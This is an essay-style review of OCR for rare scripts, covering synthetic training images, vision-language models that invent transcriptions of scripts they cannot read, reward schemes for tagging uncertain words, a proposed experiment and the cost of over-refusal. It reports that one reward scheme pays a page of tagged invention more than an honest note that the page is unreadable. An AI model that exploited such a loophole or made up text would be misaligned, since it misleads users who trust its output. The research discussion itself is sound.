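A system that reads clean artificial text well can still read real books badly. *From Zero to OCR* describes a Kashmiri system trained only on artificial images. Its character error rate (CER) was 0.39% on separate test words, 10.0% on artificial pages, 18.45% on pages from a printed book, and 49.8% on damaged historical documents. The developers chose a traditional recogniser with 100 possible characters because they feared that a language model trained on Urdu would write Urdu instead of Kashmiri.

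The artificial images can contain mistakes that nobody notices. One common way of preparing Arabic text for drawing removed the Kashmiri vowel marks without any error message. *From Zero to OCR* found that this change alone raised the character error rate on artificial pages from 10.2% to 35.2%. The team discovered the problem only by looking at the images. Anyone producing training pages for dozens of rare scripts would need to check the images for each script.

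Training a model on more scripts helps readers of those scripts, but it doesn't teach the model what to do with the others. Training on Khmer makes a model more likely to transcribe Khmer pages correctly. It includes no examples in which the right response is to stop, so it doesn't train the model to stop when given a page in N'Ko. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised more scripts than any other model in GlotOCR Bench and still hardly ever left a page blank.

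Models could also start using a newly learned script as a substitute for ones they can't read. They already tend to write Khmer when shown Javanese, and better training on Khmer might strengthen that tendency. Covering all of Unicode would not remove the problem either, because some scripts have no encoding, and an old typeface or difficult handwriting can make a familiar script unreadable.

### Does doubt about blur carry over to unknown letters?

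The two training methods define "unreadable" differently, which matters for an unfamiliar script. For He and colleagues, a character is unreadable if a person could not recognise it. By that standard, every letter on a sharp page of N'Ko is readable, and the model should transcribe it. For Guan and colleagues, a word is unreadable if the model's own transcription of it is wrong, so a model that can't read N'Ko should tag nearly every word.

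An entirely wrong transcription earns a reward of 0 without tags and 0.9 with tags around all of it, so the method could train a model on scripts it can't read, as long as someone supplied correct transcriptions. But a page of tagged invention would earn more than a short note that the page is unreadable, because the note would be much too short. A developer who preferred the note would have to change the length rule.

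Without such examples, the training would probably transfer poorly. A model trained only on damaged pages could learn to express doubt only when a page is blurred. If the ordinary transcriptions in the first stage came from sharp pages, they would also have taught it that sharp pages need no tags. Blur can be detected without checking whether a model can read the script. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes a small network that sorts photographs into sharp, blurred and uncertain before sending them to an OCR system. A sharp page of N'Ko should pass this check easily, whether or not the OCR system can read it.

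Yao and colleagues found that probes of a model's activations could detect wrong answers with several different causes. If different reading difficulties produce a common internal signal, training on blur might teach the model to act on that signal for unfamiliar scripts too. They suggest that one common cause is the loss of fine visual detail in the small component linking the image encoder to the language model. That could explain trouble with tiny or blurred letters, but a model may receive every detail of a sharp N'Ko letter and still fail to recognize it.

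Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They would train the first to tag its errors on damaged Latin text, and the second on the same images without tags. They would train the third on the tagged Latin pages plus sharp, tagged pages in 20 scripts it can't read. All three would then transcribe sharp pages in 20 other scripts. The images in GlotOCR Bench would suit the final test, and the software from Kargaran and colleagues could make the training pages.

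F1 would be misleading on the unreadable pages because nearly every word would be wrong, so a model that tagged everything would score close to 1. Researchers should instead compare the share of words tagged on unreadable pages with the share of correct words tagged on readable ones. If the copy trained on blur tagged 60% of the N'Ko words and 3% of the correctly read Latin words, its training would have carried over to a script it can't read. Rates of 4% and 3% would mean that it had learned to tag only blurred text.

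The test should also include pages that look difficult but aren't. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) does this with scientific figures, blurring some labels that nobody can then recover and others that a reader can still work out, for example from the colours in a legend. An OCR test could similarly blur a surname in one sentence and the last word of a familiar phrase in another. A model that tagged both words equally would be reacting to the blur rather than to its chance of being wrong.

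Unfamiliar scripts need a similar control, because the third copy might learn to tag anything rare. Researchers could use LoRA to teach it one of the test scripts, such as Ol Chiki, without any tags. If its tags reflect what it can read, they should disappear from Ol Chiki as the model's accuracy on that script improves, and remain on the scripts it still can't read.

The instruction should explicitly allow the model to tag text it cannot read. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models handled anomalous and ambiguous images better than earlier ones, but still tended to follow instructions so strictly that they invented answers. Asking for a confidence score may not be enough. *Know What You do Not Know* tested three VLMs on damaged images and found that the greater the damage, the worse they estimated their own uncertainty.

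### The cost of refusing too often

False alarms take time to check, though tags do less harm than refusals because the text remains available. Paper Notes gives a recall of 0.620 for the trained model, which, combined with its F1, implies a precision of about 77%. On a 500-word page with 80 wrong words, the model would tag about 65 words, 50 of them wrong. A person who checked only the tagged words would check 15 correct ones and miss 30 errors. Correcting the 50 tagged errors would raise accuracy from 84% to about 94%. A lower threshold for tagging would catch more errors but add more false alarms. When the researchers changed the reward to favour recall, precision collapsed and F1 fell to 0.558, according to Paper Notes.

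Training a model to leave gaps doesn't have to make it worse on ordinary pages. On three groups of standard OCR questions, the model trained by He and colleagues scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original model. But they don't report how often their model left out characters it could have read.

In GlotOCR Bench, dots.ocr left far more pages blank than its successor, dots.mocr, but produced about as many nearly perfect transcriptions in both the mid and low tiers. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing whole pages, but it shows that a model can leave many pages blank and still read about as well as one that guesses more.

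A crude rule would do more harm. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused all Khmer, for example, Khmer readers would lose its almost perfect transcriptions along with its failures, and they already have fewer tools than readers of English. Warnings can also become outdated. If a developer trains a model to tag its errors in Khmer and later teaches it to read Khmer, the old training may still make it tag correct words. The developer would need to collect the model's new mistakes and retrain it to tag those.
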